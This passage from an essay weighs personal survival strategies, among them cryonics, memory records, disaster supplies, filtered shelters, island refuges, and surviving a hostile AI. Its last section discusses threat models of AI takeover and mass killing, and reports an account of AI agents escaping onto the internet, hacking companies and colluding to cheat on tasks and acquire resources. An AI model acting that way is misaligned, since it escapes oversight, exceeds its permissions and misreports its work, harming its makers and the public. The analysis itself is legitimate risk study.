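The last row shows why people who expect superhuman AI soon may find cryonics more attractive. If storage has a 50% chance of lasting a century and the yearly risk of failure is constant, it has an 87% chance of lasting 20 years. A good transition in the 2040s would spare patients most of the century-long wait. But a violent or chaotic transition could bankrupt a provider or interrupt its nitrogen deliveries.

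At a 5% chance of working, cryonics adds little for the young. The person in the earlier worked example had a 2.1% chance of dying under little change or a good transition, so cryonics would add about 0.1 percentage points, or 1,050 micromorts, counting revival as survival. For the 75-year-old in the same example, it would add 1.4 points, or 14,000 micromorts. At Alcor's price of $80,000 for a head, that is 0.175 micromorts per dollar, compared with 4 for disaster preparation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to cryonics, because most of the money is paid after death, when the buyer could otherwise only leave it to heirs.

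Cryonics looks attractive if the buyer values distant years as much as near ones. A 5% chance of living another 1,400 years is worth 70 expected years. But if the buyer discounts future years at 3% a year, and revival comes after a century in storage, the same chance is worth about a month of life now.

### Records for a later reconstruction

Alexey Turchin, a Russian writer on life extension and global risks, treats personal records as a fallback if both staying alive and cryonics fail. In *Digital Immortality* (2018), he proposes that people record themselves now so that a superintelligent AI can later build a model of their mind. Some of the recording is passive, such as continuous audio, video and saved messages, but people also deliberately describe their memories, explain their preferences and answer long lists of questions. Since nobody can record everything, he suggests giving priority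 to facts that are unique to the person, important to them and useful for predicting what they would do. He also advises keeping several copies in durable forms.

Language models can already imitate a person crudely from a record of what they said. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. It predicted participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as they matched their own answers two weeks later. Models given only basic demographic facts scored about 71%, so most of the accuracy came from what people have in common with others like them. Predicting survey answers also doesn't show that a model could reproduce someone's memories.

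Records contain far less information than a brain. Someone who says 16,000 words a day for ten years produces about 58 million words, or roughly 350 megabytes of text. The Brain Preservation Foundation puts the number of synapses in a human brain at 150 trillion. At one bit each, they would fill almost 19 terabytes, more than 50,000 times as much as the text. Much of the information in synapses is probably irrelevant to who a person is, and video would add a great deal to the record. But memories that someone never mentioned or acted on would be missing, and an AI could only invent plausible substitutes.

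Recording costs little money, and a family may treasure the result whether or not anyone ever reconstructs the person. But it creates a detailed file that a thief could use for impersonation, and it records friends and relatives who may not have agreed to take part.

### Whether a copy would be the same person

Emulation and reconstruction from records both produce a copy, and philosophers disagree about whether a person could survive that way. David Chalmers sets out the arguments on both sides in *Uploading: A Philosophical Analysis* (2014). The argument against survival goes roughly like this:

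1. If a harmless scan produced a copy while the original walked away, the copy would be someone else.
2. Destroying the original during the scan changes nothing about the copy.
3. So the copy is still someone else, and the original is dead.

The argument that a person would survive being scanned and copied starts with a case in which surgeons replace a living brain one neuron at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. The person talks throughout and never seems to die. If they survive a replacement that takes a year, it is hard to say why they would not survive one that takes an hour or a second, and a very fast replacement is much like a scan and copy. Chalmers considers gradual replacement the safest route, but nobody could use it on a fixed brain, which has already stopped working.

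Derek Parfit disputed the importance of whether a copy would be the same person in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two copies of one person cannot both be that person, since they are not each other. But each could have the original's memories, character and plans, and Parfit thought people had reason to care about this continuity, whether or not it counted as identity. On his view, a good emulation is about as good as ordinary survival, but a reconstruction from records is much worse because many different minds would fit the same records.

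An upload's belief that it is the original person would not settle whether it is. The Genetic Literacy Project's *What makes us human?* speculates that an upload would wake up and think, "Wow, here I am again". It would have the original's memories, so it would think this whether or not it was the same person.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, 27% accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation is survival, and 54% that it is death. For a reader who gives survival a one-in-three chance and expects revival to mean copying, the 5% falls to about 1.7%. Physically repairing the original brain avoids much of this difficulty, which is one reason to prefer a method that leaves repair possible. Nectome lets its customers rule out destructive scanning, or ask the company to wait until 1,000 other people have gone through it and been happy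 with the result.

### Waking up in a bad future

Some people reject cryonics because they fear what would happen to them if it worked. Whoever controls a preserved brain could revive the person as a slave, an experimental subject or a curiosity. An emulation would be especially vulnerable, since whoever controlled it could copy it, alter it and prevent it from dying. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also mention that someone could extract private memories from a preserved brain without permission.

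One reply is that revival would be difficult, so the people most likely to attempt it are those who care about the patient. A hostile AI that wanted minds to exploit could make new ones more easily than it could repair old ones. This is reassuring about cruelty for its own sake, but less so about a regime that already holds preserved brains and wants information or cheap labour. Nectome offers to cremate customers if it is about to lose custody of them. That protects them only if the company can act in time, and nothing similar works for personal records once other people have copies.

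The weight given to the danger of a terrible revival should depend on how bad it would be. If it would be as bad as a good revival would be good, then cryonics is worthwhile, judged only by the quality of the revival, as long as good revivals are more likely than terrible ones. If it would be ten times as bad, fewer than one in eleven revivals can be terrible. There is no evidence for estimating that fraction, and a person who puts great weight on avoiding extreme suffering can reasonably decline cryonics even if it is free.

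## Preparing for disasters that some people survive

The earlier worked example used guesses for a person's chance of surviving a disaster, 0.85 without preparation and 0.87 with it. Past disasters give some idea of how large the gain could be, because precautions can't save more people than would otherwise have died. Dividing the deaths by the number of residents gives the largest increase in an average resident's chance of survival that perfect preparation could have achieved.

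| Disaster | Deaths | Micromorts per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Texas power failure, February 2021 | 246 (official count) | 8 |
| Chicago heatwave, July 1995 | About 740 | 260 |
| Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico, 2017 | About 2,975 | 900 |
| Covid-19, United States, to early 2023 | About 1.1 million | 3,300 |

The assumed gain of two percentage points is 20,000 micromorts, six times the average American's risk of dying of Covid. Preparation can help that much only in a far deadlier disaster, like the one in the example, which killed about one person in seven. Some people who worry about AI expect disasters on that scale. A reader who expects nothing worse than another Covid has reason to assume a much smaller gain, especially if they are young, since about three-quarters of the Americans who died of Covid were 65 or over.

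### What kills people, and for how long

An engineered pandemic would kill mainly by infection, but also by filling hospitals so that other patients go untreated. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) reports on new AI-designed viruses that kill the bacterium *E. coli*. Making a virus that attacks people would take many more steps, and the work still requires a lot of manual effort in a laboratory.

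The most useful thing a household can buy against an airborne disease is a respirator that seals to the face or an air purifier. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that some physical defences could be surprisingly cheap and would give people time to develop medical ones. Britain gave its first Covid vaccine doses outside trials eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and most young adults waited several months more. Two weeks of food won't last until a vaccine arrives, but it lets a household stay out of the shops at the start, when nobody knows how dangerous the disease is.

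Cyberattacks on power, water or payments would kill people by cutting off things they depend on. In the Texas power failure, which was caused by cold weather, the state attributed 161 of the 246 deaths to cold and 19 to carbon monoxide, which generators and charcoal grills give off. Warm bedding and a battery-powered carbon monoxide alarm would have been more useful than a large store of food. Power cuts also stop water pumps, card readers and home oxygen machines, so people need some water, cash and a plan for any medical equipment.

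Known cyberattacks on power grids have caused short outages so far. The hackers who switched off part of Ukraine's grid in December 2015 left about 225,000 customers without electricity for a few hours. Physical damage takes much longer to repair. Nishant Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria and found that they went an average of 84 days without electricity and 68 without water between the storm and the end of the year. Delayed or interrupted medical care accounted for about a third of the deaths the households reported. A month's spare supply of medicine might help someone who takes it daily more than anything else they store.

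In a nuclear war, blast and fire kill people near the explosion, and radioactive fallout kills people downwind. Fallout weakens quickly. As a rule of thumb, radiation falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so it drops to 10% of its one-hour level after seven hours, 1% after two days and 0.1% after two weeks. The US government therefore tells people to go inside, preferably to a basement, and stay there for at least a day. Potassium iodide tablets, which people often stockpile for nuclear war, protect only the thyroid gland.

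After a nuclear war, hunger could kill many more people than the bombs. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia would put enough soot into the atmosphere to starve more than five billion people. A cupboard of food would not last through several years of failed harvests. In a conventional war, the best protection is often to leave before the fighting arrives, which takes valid passports, money and somewhere to go.

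### A week's effort and a few hundred pounds

A July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum tries to set a limit on how much of this is worth doing. Its author thinks that preparation is useless if everyone dies and pointless if life goes on as normal. It can help in between, for example in a pandemic worse than Covid, a cyberattack on infrastructure, severe unrest, or an incident in which a rogue AI damages the internet before people contain it. Since nobody knows which of these will happen, the author favours cheap measures that are useful in many of them:

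- a reusable respirator with spare filters, for roughly £20 to £40 per person
- unique passwords kept in a password manager, two-factor authentication, automatic updates, disk encryption and backups, at least one of them offline
- an agreement with family and close friends never to send money or private information in response to an urgent message without checking through another channel
- food, water, medicine and batteries for one or two weeks

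A respirator has to fit, and its owner has to practise checking the seal and may have to shave off a beard. According to the post, people with money and space might store enough supplies for a month or two, though the benefit is less certain. The whole effort should take perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds, after which people should go back to helping prevent the disasters.

The measures against hacking and impersonation mostly protect savings rather than lives. They are still useful even if no disaster comes, because criminals can already use AI to copy a relative's voice.

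The advice on supplies closely matches what governments and relief organisations recommend.

| Adviser | Supplies to keep at home |
|---|---|
| European Commission (2025) | At least 72 hours |
| Swedish government | At least a week |
| German civil protection office | Three days, ideally ten |
| American Red Cross | Two weeks, plus three days' worth to carry in an evacuation |
| July 2026 forum post | One or two weeks |

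Sweden recommends three litres of water per person per day, so a family of four needs 168 litres for two weeks. That weighs about as much as two adults, and storing it may be the hardest part of the plan in a small flat.

At the earlier break-even rate of 2.3 micromorts an hour, 40 hours of preparation must remove 92 micromorts to be worth the time, ignoring the money spent. Preparing for a power failure like the one in Texas could not be worth 40 hours even if the failure were certain to happen. Preparing for a pandemic as deadly as Covid, with a 20% chance of happening, could be worth it if the preparation prevented at least one in seven of the deaths. If one person's 40 hours protect a family of four, each member's risk needs to fall by only 23 micromorts. Stopping early also improves the case, because buying respirators, an alarm and some bottled water takes an afternoon and probably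 provides much of the benefit.

### What early preparation achieved

There seems to be no good study of whether people in households that stocked up before Covid were less likely to die, so the evidence is indirect. On 29 February 2020, the US Surgeon General told Americans to stop buying masks because hospitals were running short. Five weeks later, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that everyone wear cloth face coverings. During those weeks, people who already owned a respirator had better protection than others could buy, and they had it without adding to the hospital shortage.

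Jason Abaluck and colleagues tested mask promotion in a trial with more than 340,000 adults in 600 Bangladeshi villages. Promotion raised proper mask use from 13% to 42% and reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9%. In villages that received surgical masks, the reduction among people over 60 was 35%. The trial measured the effect of promotion on whole villages, where most people still did not wear masks properly, so the results understate how much a mask protects someone who always wears it. A well-fitted respirator filters better than a surgical mask, but most people would find it unpleasant to wear through a year of work.

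During the COVID-19 pandemic, stored food helped people stay at home only if their jobs allowed them to. Yea-Hung Chen and colleagues compared deaths among working-age Californians from March to October 2020 with deaths in earlier years. Deaths rose by 39% among food and farm workers and by about 60% among cooks. For people in those jobs, a few months' savings or an employer who supplied good masks might have helped more than stored food.

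Stronger evidence that shelter saves lives comes from the cyclone that killed about 138,000 people in Bangladesh in 1991. Caryn Bern and colleagues surveyed 1,123 people in the area. About 22% of those who did not reach a concrete or brick building died, while everyone who took refuge in one survived. The people who reached shelter may have been fitter or lived closer, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Governments and charities had built many of these buildings, but households had to know where the nearest one was and leave in time.

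Neighbours often arrive before official help. By one widely cited estimate, the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, trapped about 35,000 people, and relatives and neighbours rescued more than three-quarters of them. The people they pulled out were also more likely to be alive than those the emergency services reached, partly because the neighbours got there first.

In the Chicago heatwave that same year, Jan Semenza and colleagues compared 339 people who died with similar people who survived. Living alone more than doubled the odds of death, and a working air conditioner cut them by about 70%. The sociologist Eric Klinenberg argued that busy streets and shops had protected one poor neighbourhood, where the death rate was a tenth of that in the neighbourhood next door. Mitchell Duneier objected that comparing neighbourhoods can't show why particular people died, a problem shared by the research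 on fatalism and tornadoes. Klinenberg's comparison is also based on about two dozen deaths. The finding about living alone is more reliable, though illness could explain some of the link, since it can both isolate people and kill them.

These cases are a reason to spend some of the 40 hours on other people. Someone who knows which neighbour depends on an oxygen machine and has a few spare respirators to give away may save someone else's life. They are also more likely to have a friend who comes to help when they need it.

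### Leaving London in 2022

Samotsvety's March 2022 estimate of 24 micromorts for a month in London assumed that a well-informed person had a 75% chance of getting out before a bomb fell. For someone who wasn't ready to leave and had no chance of getting out, the estimate would be four times as high, at 96 micromorts.

| Plan | Risk over the month | Expected life lost, with 50 years left |
|---|---|---|
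| Stay whatever happens | 94 micromorts | 41 hours |
| Stay, but leave if the war escalates | 24 micromorts | 10 hours |
| Leave at once for a place that nobody would bomb | About 0 | About 0 |

Being ready to leave gained 31 hours of expected life. Packing passports, fuelling the car and finding a friend in the countryside who would agree to a visit might have taken an afternoon. Leaving at once gained only ten hours more, and most people would have lost more than that to disrupted work. Leaving made more sense for someone who could work just as well from a relative's spare room. The benefit also depended on whose forecast was used. Daniel Filan, who contributed to Samotsvety's estimate, separately estimated the risk at about 100 micromorts, or nearly two days of life.

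In October 2022, Samotsvety put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month at 5.3%. If that happened, the group gave a 2.5% chance that nuclear war would spread beyond Ukraine in the following month and, if it did spread, a 14% chance that a bomb would hit London within another month. The chance of a strike on London after Russia had used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine would have been about 0.36%. Using the March figures for escape and survival, that is a risk of roughly 700 micromorts, or an expected loss of 13 days of life. Leaving for two months would then have been reasonable for many people, so the group recommended using a Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine as the trigger to leave.

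Russia didn't use a nuclear weapon, so Londoners who stayed weren't harmed by one. That outcome barely helps to judge the estimate, because London would still have had a more than 99.8% chance of escaping even if the risk had been ten times as high.

Later reporting suggests that the autumn was more dangerous than the forecasters could tell. The journalist Bob Woodward writes in *War* (2024) that the White House at one point saw a 50% chance that Russia would use a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Replacing 5.3% with 50% raises the risk to a Londoner from about 37 micromorts to 350, an expected loss of more than six days of life. The secret intelligence behind the 50% estimate may also have been wrong.

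In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. If half of wars on that scale included a strike on London, which is only a guess, and the March 2022 figures for escape and survival still applied, the average risk from nuclear war in London would be 20 micromorts a month on the experts' forecast and 4 on the superforecasters'. The experts' monthly figure is almost as high as Samotsvety's estimate for March 2022. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites still higher estimates, of 0.3% to 3% a year, for accidental nuclear war alone.

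A permanent move would avoid about 240 micromorts a year on the experts' forecast, or 48 on the superforecasters'. Driving an extra 20 miles a day adds about 77 a year at American death rates. A Londoner who had to drive that much more after moving to the countryside would still be safer there on the experts' forecast, but slightly safer staying in London on the superforecasters'.

### Filtered shelters

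The cheapest protection against airborne disease beyond a respirator is an air purifier that keeps working in a power cut. A purifier that can run from a 12-volt battery costs about $164, and a battery and parts to run it for over a week cost about $188. It cleans around 240 cubic metres of air an hour, enough to filter all the air in an ordinary bedroom several times.

A more ambitious design addresses the threat of mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Nobody has made such bacteria, but Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* describes the 299-page technical report in which scientists set out the danger. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise the bacteria, which could then spread through soil, water and air.

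In *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as USD10,000*, Ulrik Horn proposes a plastic tent inside a garage or barn. Fans push air into the tent through several filters in a row, keeping the pressure higher inside than outside, so air leaks out through any small hole rather than in. The outer building is meant to stop gusts of wind from overcoming that pressure.

Horn's calculation of how much filtering the tent needs goes as follows:

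1. Four people need at most 160 cubic metres of fresh air a day, or about 58,000 a year, which Horn rounds up to 100,000.
2. The dirtiest air on record, in dust storms, holds about ten million living microbes per cubic metre, so the filters would face about a trillion in a year.
3. A single mirror bacterium might kill everyone inside, so the chance that even one gets through should be no more than 1%.
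4. The filters can therefore let through only one microbe in 100 trillion.

The Los Alamos laboratory tested filters in series on plutonium dust and found that they let through about one particle in a trillion on average and one in ten billion at worst. At those rates, between one and a hundred bacteria would enter Horn's tent in a year. He expects extra filters to solve this problem, but he cites no test showing that they would.

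The materials for six people, including food, power and a water supply, cost $46,400, or $7,733 each, excluding labour and any profit. *Last Line of Defense*, a version of the proposal on LessWrong, describes a first unit for up to four people. The reported price of the commercial model is $39,000.

People in the tents would also need electricity, which Horn hopes governments would keep on. Trips outside would be dangerous because the best protective suits he found fall far short of the tent's standard. One commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the main threat is to the food supply, which a shelter can't fix. The commenter thought the shelters made more sense against ordinary pandemics and bioweapons, for which much less filtering might be enough. Horn sees the tents as a way to buy time while others make the outside habitable again, and he would rather see most effort go into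 preventing mirror bacteria. An ordinary house leaks too much air to be a good substitute for a tent. *Surviving Mirror Life*, by a building specialist, bases this on thousands of pressure tests.

### Bunkers and the stories about them

Ron Hubbard's company in Texas sells bunkers for $20,000 to several million dollars, according to Fortune (2024). He says they protect against tornadoes, fallout, pandemics and volcanic eruptions. The Independent reports that some can supply filtered air for 30 days. That is ample for fallout, but far too short for a nuclear winter or a pandemic like Covid. Exame (2026) lists a $40 million bunker from the Czech firm Oppidum that includes an art vault.

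In the worked example, a bunker that made survival certain in any disaster would remove 30,000 micromorts. For one person paying $20,000, that is 1.5 micromorts per dollar, compared with 4 for ordinary supplies. A real bunker would do worse, because its owner may be at work when the disaster starts.

The original reporting on technology billionaires' bunkers supports less than the retellings suggest, though many people take the bunkers as a sign of what insiders know about AI.

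*Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Dupré, 2025) repeats a remark by Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that the company would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing AGI. The remark comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), whose source was a researcher who was present. According to Hao, Sutskever wanted to protect the company's scientists from governments that would want the technology, not from the AI. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) quote a researcher who said that Sutskever and others expected AGI to bring about "a rapture". None of these accounts shows that OpenAI built a bunker.

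A 2016 *New Yorker* profile, published six years before ChatGPT's release, reported that Sam Altman had guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks. He was worried about a synthetic virus and nuclear war as well as AI. When asked about a bunker in 2023, he said none of it would help if AGI went wrong.

Mark Zuckerberg's underground space in Hawaii is better documented. *Wired* reported in 2023, partly from planning documents, that it would cover about 5,000 square feet and have a blast-resistant door. Zuckerberg has called it "a little shelter". Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, guessed in a January 2017 *New Yorker* article that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some kind of apocalypse insurance, including holiday homes abroad. Exame repeated the claim in September 2026.

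The investor Peter Thiel became a New Zealand citizen in 2011 and later bought a large estate near Wānaka. In 2022 the local council rejected his plans for a partly buried building there. His application described it as a lodge for guests, though press reports often call it a bunker. Rich people can afford many precautions they will probably never need, so their purchases are weak evidence about the size of the danger.

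A remote house has some of the same practical problems as a bunker, since its owner has to get there and someone has to repair the pump. In the United States, Covid struck the big cities first, but by 2021 the total death rate was higher in rural areas, where people were older, less likely to accept vaccination and further from large hospitals. Distance delayed the disease by a few months, which can be valuable if people use the time to prepare or if a vaccine is close.

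### Islands as refuges

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, have asked which countries could keep a technological society going through a catastrophe. In *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (2020), they compared 20 island states with no land borders and more than 250,000 people. They used published data on nine features relevant to resilience, covering location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the rest well behind. They cautioned that they had not fully examined how quickly each country could close its borders.

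Their later *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* combined 14 international indices into a score from 0 to 1. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. The two rankings agree, but this only mildly supports either, since the same researchers chose similar measures for both. Covid provided a more independent test. New Zealand closed its borders early, and its total deaths from 2020 to 2022 were close to the number expected from earlier trends.

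Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, looked for islands that could still feed themselves after a severe loss of sunlight, then compared them on indices of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu scored best. But New Zealand imports its refined fuel and many essential parts, and Boyd and Wilson warn that the loss of trade could cause rapid social breakdown there even if people had enough to eat. In a University of Otago news release, they said they knew of no government plan for such a catastrophe, not even for rationing.

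The food supply is less secure than the ranking suggests. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* finds that New Zealand doesn't grow enough frost-resistant crops to feed its people after a nuclear war. The country would have to grow more of them, protect other crops from frost, or keep producing meat and milk from animals that graze on hardy grass. *No Place to Hide*, a review of regional resilience, also favours large islands over small ones, which are more exposed to tsunamis and rising seas and may have economies too small to support themselves. According to the review, fuel and medicine can run out quickly on an island that makes neither.

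All these studies are about whether a society would survive, not whether a newcomer who owns a holiday house there would. When New Zealand closed its border in March 2020, it shut out almost everyone who was not a citizen or resident. Even citizens abroad later had to wait for a room in a quarantine hotel, and from September 2021 they entered a lottery for one. A foreigner who owned land in New Zealand but had no right to live there would probably have been shut out during the pandemic.

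## What one person could do if AI itself became hostile

Unlike a storm or a power failure, an AI that wanted people dead could notice their preparations and work around them. Many writers therefore assume that individuals would be helpless against it. *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* instead proposes ways for individuals to survive.

### Four threats and four responses

The post sorts the danger by whom the AI is hostile to, and recommends a different response to each kind.

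| Hostile to | Why people die | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The AI wants their atoms, or the Earth's, for something else | Get as far away as possible |
| Selected people | They threaten its survival | Be harmless, above all by not building a rival AI |
| A large group | Someone gave the AI the task of genocide | Move to a neutral country |
| Everyone | The AI sees all humans as a threat | Welcome the new ruler and adapt |

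The post starts from the premise that death is already the default, so any chance is worth taking. This is a fair answer to despair, but it ignores when people die. An AI that kills a healthy 35-year-old takes about 46 years of expected life from them.

The premise also doesn't show that a particular plan is worth the time it takes. Suppose that buying a seagoing boat and learning to sail it takes 2,000 hours, including the hours worked to pay for it. At the earlier break-even rate of 2.3 micromorts an hour, the boat must reduce its owner's risk of death by 4,600 micromorts. If an AI has a 10% chance of destroying life on land, the boat must save at least one owner in 22 when that happens. Whether it could depends on the AI's goals and limits.

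### Distance

Moving far away protects a person if the AI can get the materials it wants elsewhere and something stops it before it reaches that person. The post suggests a Mars colony, or uploading one's mind and transmitting it towards habitable planets. Mars has no colony, nobody can upload a mind, and a transmitted mind would need a machine already at the destination to run it.

For the short term, the post recommends a good boat, because the ocean would be a low-priority source of atoms, or a home in a region without ores or rare metals. Both options are available, but an AI could kill people in either place without wanting their atoms. One commenter imagined an AI launching millions of missiles into space and polluting the atmosphere with their exhaust. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) lists boiling oceans as a possible by-product of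 very fast industrial growth. Nate Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that the Earth would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun to collect its energy. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that people "tend to die as a side effect" when an indifferent AI uses the world's resources.

Someone far away could still survive an AI that wrecked one region before people, or another AI, defeated it. The boat's owner would then need food, fuel and a safe port, much as after a war.

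### Harmlessness and usefulness

An AI that feared rivals might kill the people able to build one and ignore everyone else as not worth the effort of killing. Being harmless would protect a person only if the AI could tell harmless people from dangerous ones and preferred sorting them to killing everyone.

The advice to avoid being a threat to AI gains nearly everyone nothing, because someone who has never worked on AI, such as a nurse or a bus driver, can't become any less of a threat. An AI researcher could change jobs. But the post also urges readers to help with alignment, and an AI trying to stay in power might single out people who specialise in controlling it.

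Soares doubts that an AI would separate harmless people from dangerous ones. A population that has built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring everyone. One reader replied that running several superintelligent guards for every person would take little energy compared with what that person needs to live. If so, harmless people have more to fear from a weak AI, which might kill them because it can't yet control them.

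Commenters on the survival post objected that people kill many ants. They thought a person would have to be valuable to the AI to survive, or at least take more resources to kill than they use up. To find people valuable, the AI would have to want something they provide and be unable to get it with fewer resources in another way, including by force.

Yudkowsky doubts that people could meet that condition. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he compares buying the Earth's sunlight from a superintelligence to getting $77 from the billionaire Bernard Arnault for one cookie. Even if Arnault wanted a cookie that much, he could buy one for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky also disputes the seemingly more hopeful reasoning of some economists, who say that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. He answers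 that this doesn't guarantee that a worker produces enough to be worth feeding, and that horses stopped doing so when cars arrived. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that nobody needs to trade with people they can rob or force to work.

The one realistic way A. Nobody sees for people to survive an AGI devoted to a single task is to serve as its caretakers. This would work only if the AI expected failures its own machines couldn't handle and was unable to build a better caretaker. A temporary version is easier to imagine, in which an AI needs engineers to run power stations until robots can replace them. No one knows which skills would count or how long the need would last, and a person who makes themselves useful to a hostile AI also helps it to win.

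### Moving to a neutral country, or submitting

In the post's example of an attack on a large group, North Korea builds the first AGI and sends millions of self-replicating drones to kill Americans. The AI obeys its owners, so they set the limits of the attack. Moving to a neutral country works if the owners choose victims by location, keep control of the drones and respect that country's borders. If they choose victims by nationality, an American in Switzerland is still a target. Even so, moving abroad is the most practical of the four proposals, because it could also protect someone from a conventional or nuclear war.

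The post's response to an AI that sees everyone as a threat is to submit. It assumes the AI would feel threatened for only a few seconds, until it had copied itself across the internet and disabled every rival project. After that, people could do nothing to stop it, so submission would achieve nothing, since someone who cursed the AI would be as powerless as someone who welcomed it. If people could still do harm, the AI would have to judge whether their surrender was sincere, because a saboteur would surrender too.

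Human conquerors often accept surrender because they want subjects. LessWrong commenters on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* made this point about coups and argued that an AI would have no such reason for restraint. Greenblatt replied that mass killing can provoke a stronger response, so an AI that was steadily gaining power might avoid it. That gives the AI a reason to avoid killing people for a while, whether or not any particular person has submitted.

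### Whether a takeover would kill everyone

All four proposals are useless if a takeover leaves no survivors, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Present methods will produce a superintelligence whose goals have little to do with human welfare.
2. More matter and energy help with almost any goal.
3. People occupy matter and energy that the AI could use, and they might build a rival to it.
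4. Flourishing people are not the most efficient way to achieve almost anything else.
5. The AI will therefore destroy people or what they live on, unless it cares about them in exactly the right way.

*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, but doesn't claim certainty. It compares the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save him.

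Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, roughly agree that an AI would give up only a tiny share of its resources by sparing people. Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth receives about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light, the same share that $77 is of Arnault's $170 billion. Christiano wrote in reply to Soares that killing people might gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. They disagree about whether the AI would give up even that much. Yudkowsky thinks it would give up nothing for a goal it doesn't have. Christiano thinks that minds usually have messy preferences. Humanity, for example, would spend far more than a trillionth of its resources, about $100 a year, on things that people barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well.

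Christiano still gave a takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions. He thought the most likely reason was conflict between AIs, because a few days' head start could decide a war even if it made no difference in the long run. A weak AI might kill people to win, and some AIs might have goals incompatible with human life. He considered pure indifference less likely than any of these causes.

Greenblatt's more recent estimate is that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He counts it as death if an AI rewires someone into a very different person without their informed consent. Most of the extinction risk comes from industrial growth. He expects that keeping people alive would delay that growth by less than a month, and thinks an AI is about 85% likely to care enough about people to accept the delay. But he also sees about a 20%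 chance that such slight concern isn't enough, for example because the AI is impatient, is racing other AIs, or never gets round to such a minor priority. That leaves about a 70% chance that slight concern saves most people from industrial growth, though they could still die in the takeover itself.

One reader objected that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly prefers living people to dead ones might still prefer one more galaxy to keeping people alive. Greenblatt answered that he meant a willingness to make small sacrifices, like that of people who wouldn't wipe out an alien planet for its materials if they could leave it alone with little loss. Much depends on the form an AI's preferences take, which nobody can yet predict.

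An AI might also spare people because someone else would reward it. Greenblatt suggests the reward could come from aliens the AI might meet later. It could also come from distant beings the AI could never contact but whose side of a bargain it could predict, which is called acausal trade. A reader of Redwood Research's version put the chance that an AI would care even a little, for any of these reasons, at no more than 10–15%. Another reader thought whoever offered the reward might want people stored, as uploads or in stasis, rather than living freely on Earth.

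Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI's slight concern for humans could still end badly for them. People who love nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that liked people might similarly want to change them. It might also count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous kind. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more optimistic and treats it as likely that slight concern would leave humans alive and reasonably comfortable, but without power.

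Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic, raising his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity from about 25% to 35%. He also gave only a 35% chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He remained more hopeful about trade.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped onto the internet that summer, hacked other companies and cooperated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These incidents are evidence that AIs can act against their makers' wishes, which a takeover would require. They are much weaker evidence about how an AI would treat people once it no longer needed to fear them, and so is the good behaviour of most current AIs. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026),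 Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about how relevant that behaviour is.

### Who lives if some people live

If an AI takeover killed half of humanity, a person's private choices would be useful only if they affected which half that person was in. A respirator might save its owner if the AI released a virus that half the population survived. But neither a respirator nor a boat would change anyone's chances if the AI scanned everyone and spared every second person.

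| Why some people survive | What decides who they are | What a private choice can change |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cares slightly about people or expects a reward for sparing them | A rule chosen by the AI, perhaps covering everyone then alive | Whether the person lives long enough to benefit |
| The AI keeps a small sample, as in a zoo | Criteria nobody knows | Nothing that a person could plan |
| The AI needs workers for a time | Skills and location | Perhaps a little, until machines replace them |
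| The AI wins with a disease or a war that doesn't kill everyone | Exposure, location and luck | About as much as in any other pandemic or war |
| People defeat the AI after it has killed many of them | Exposure, location and luck | About as much as in any other pandemic or war |

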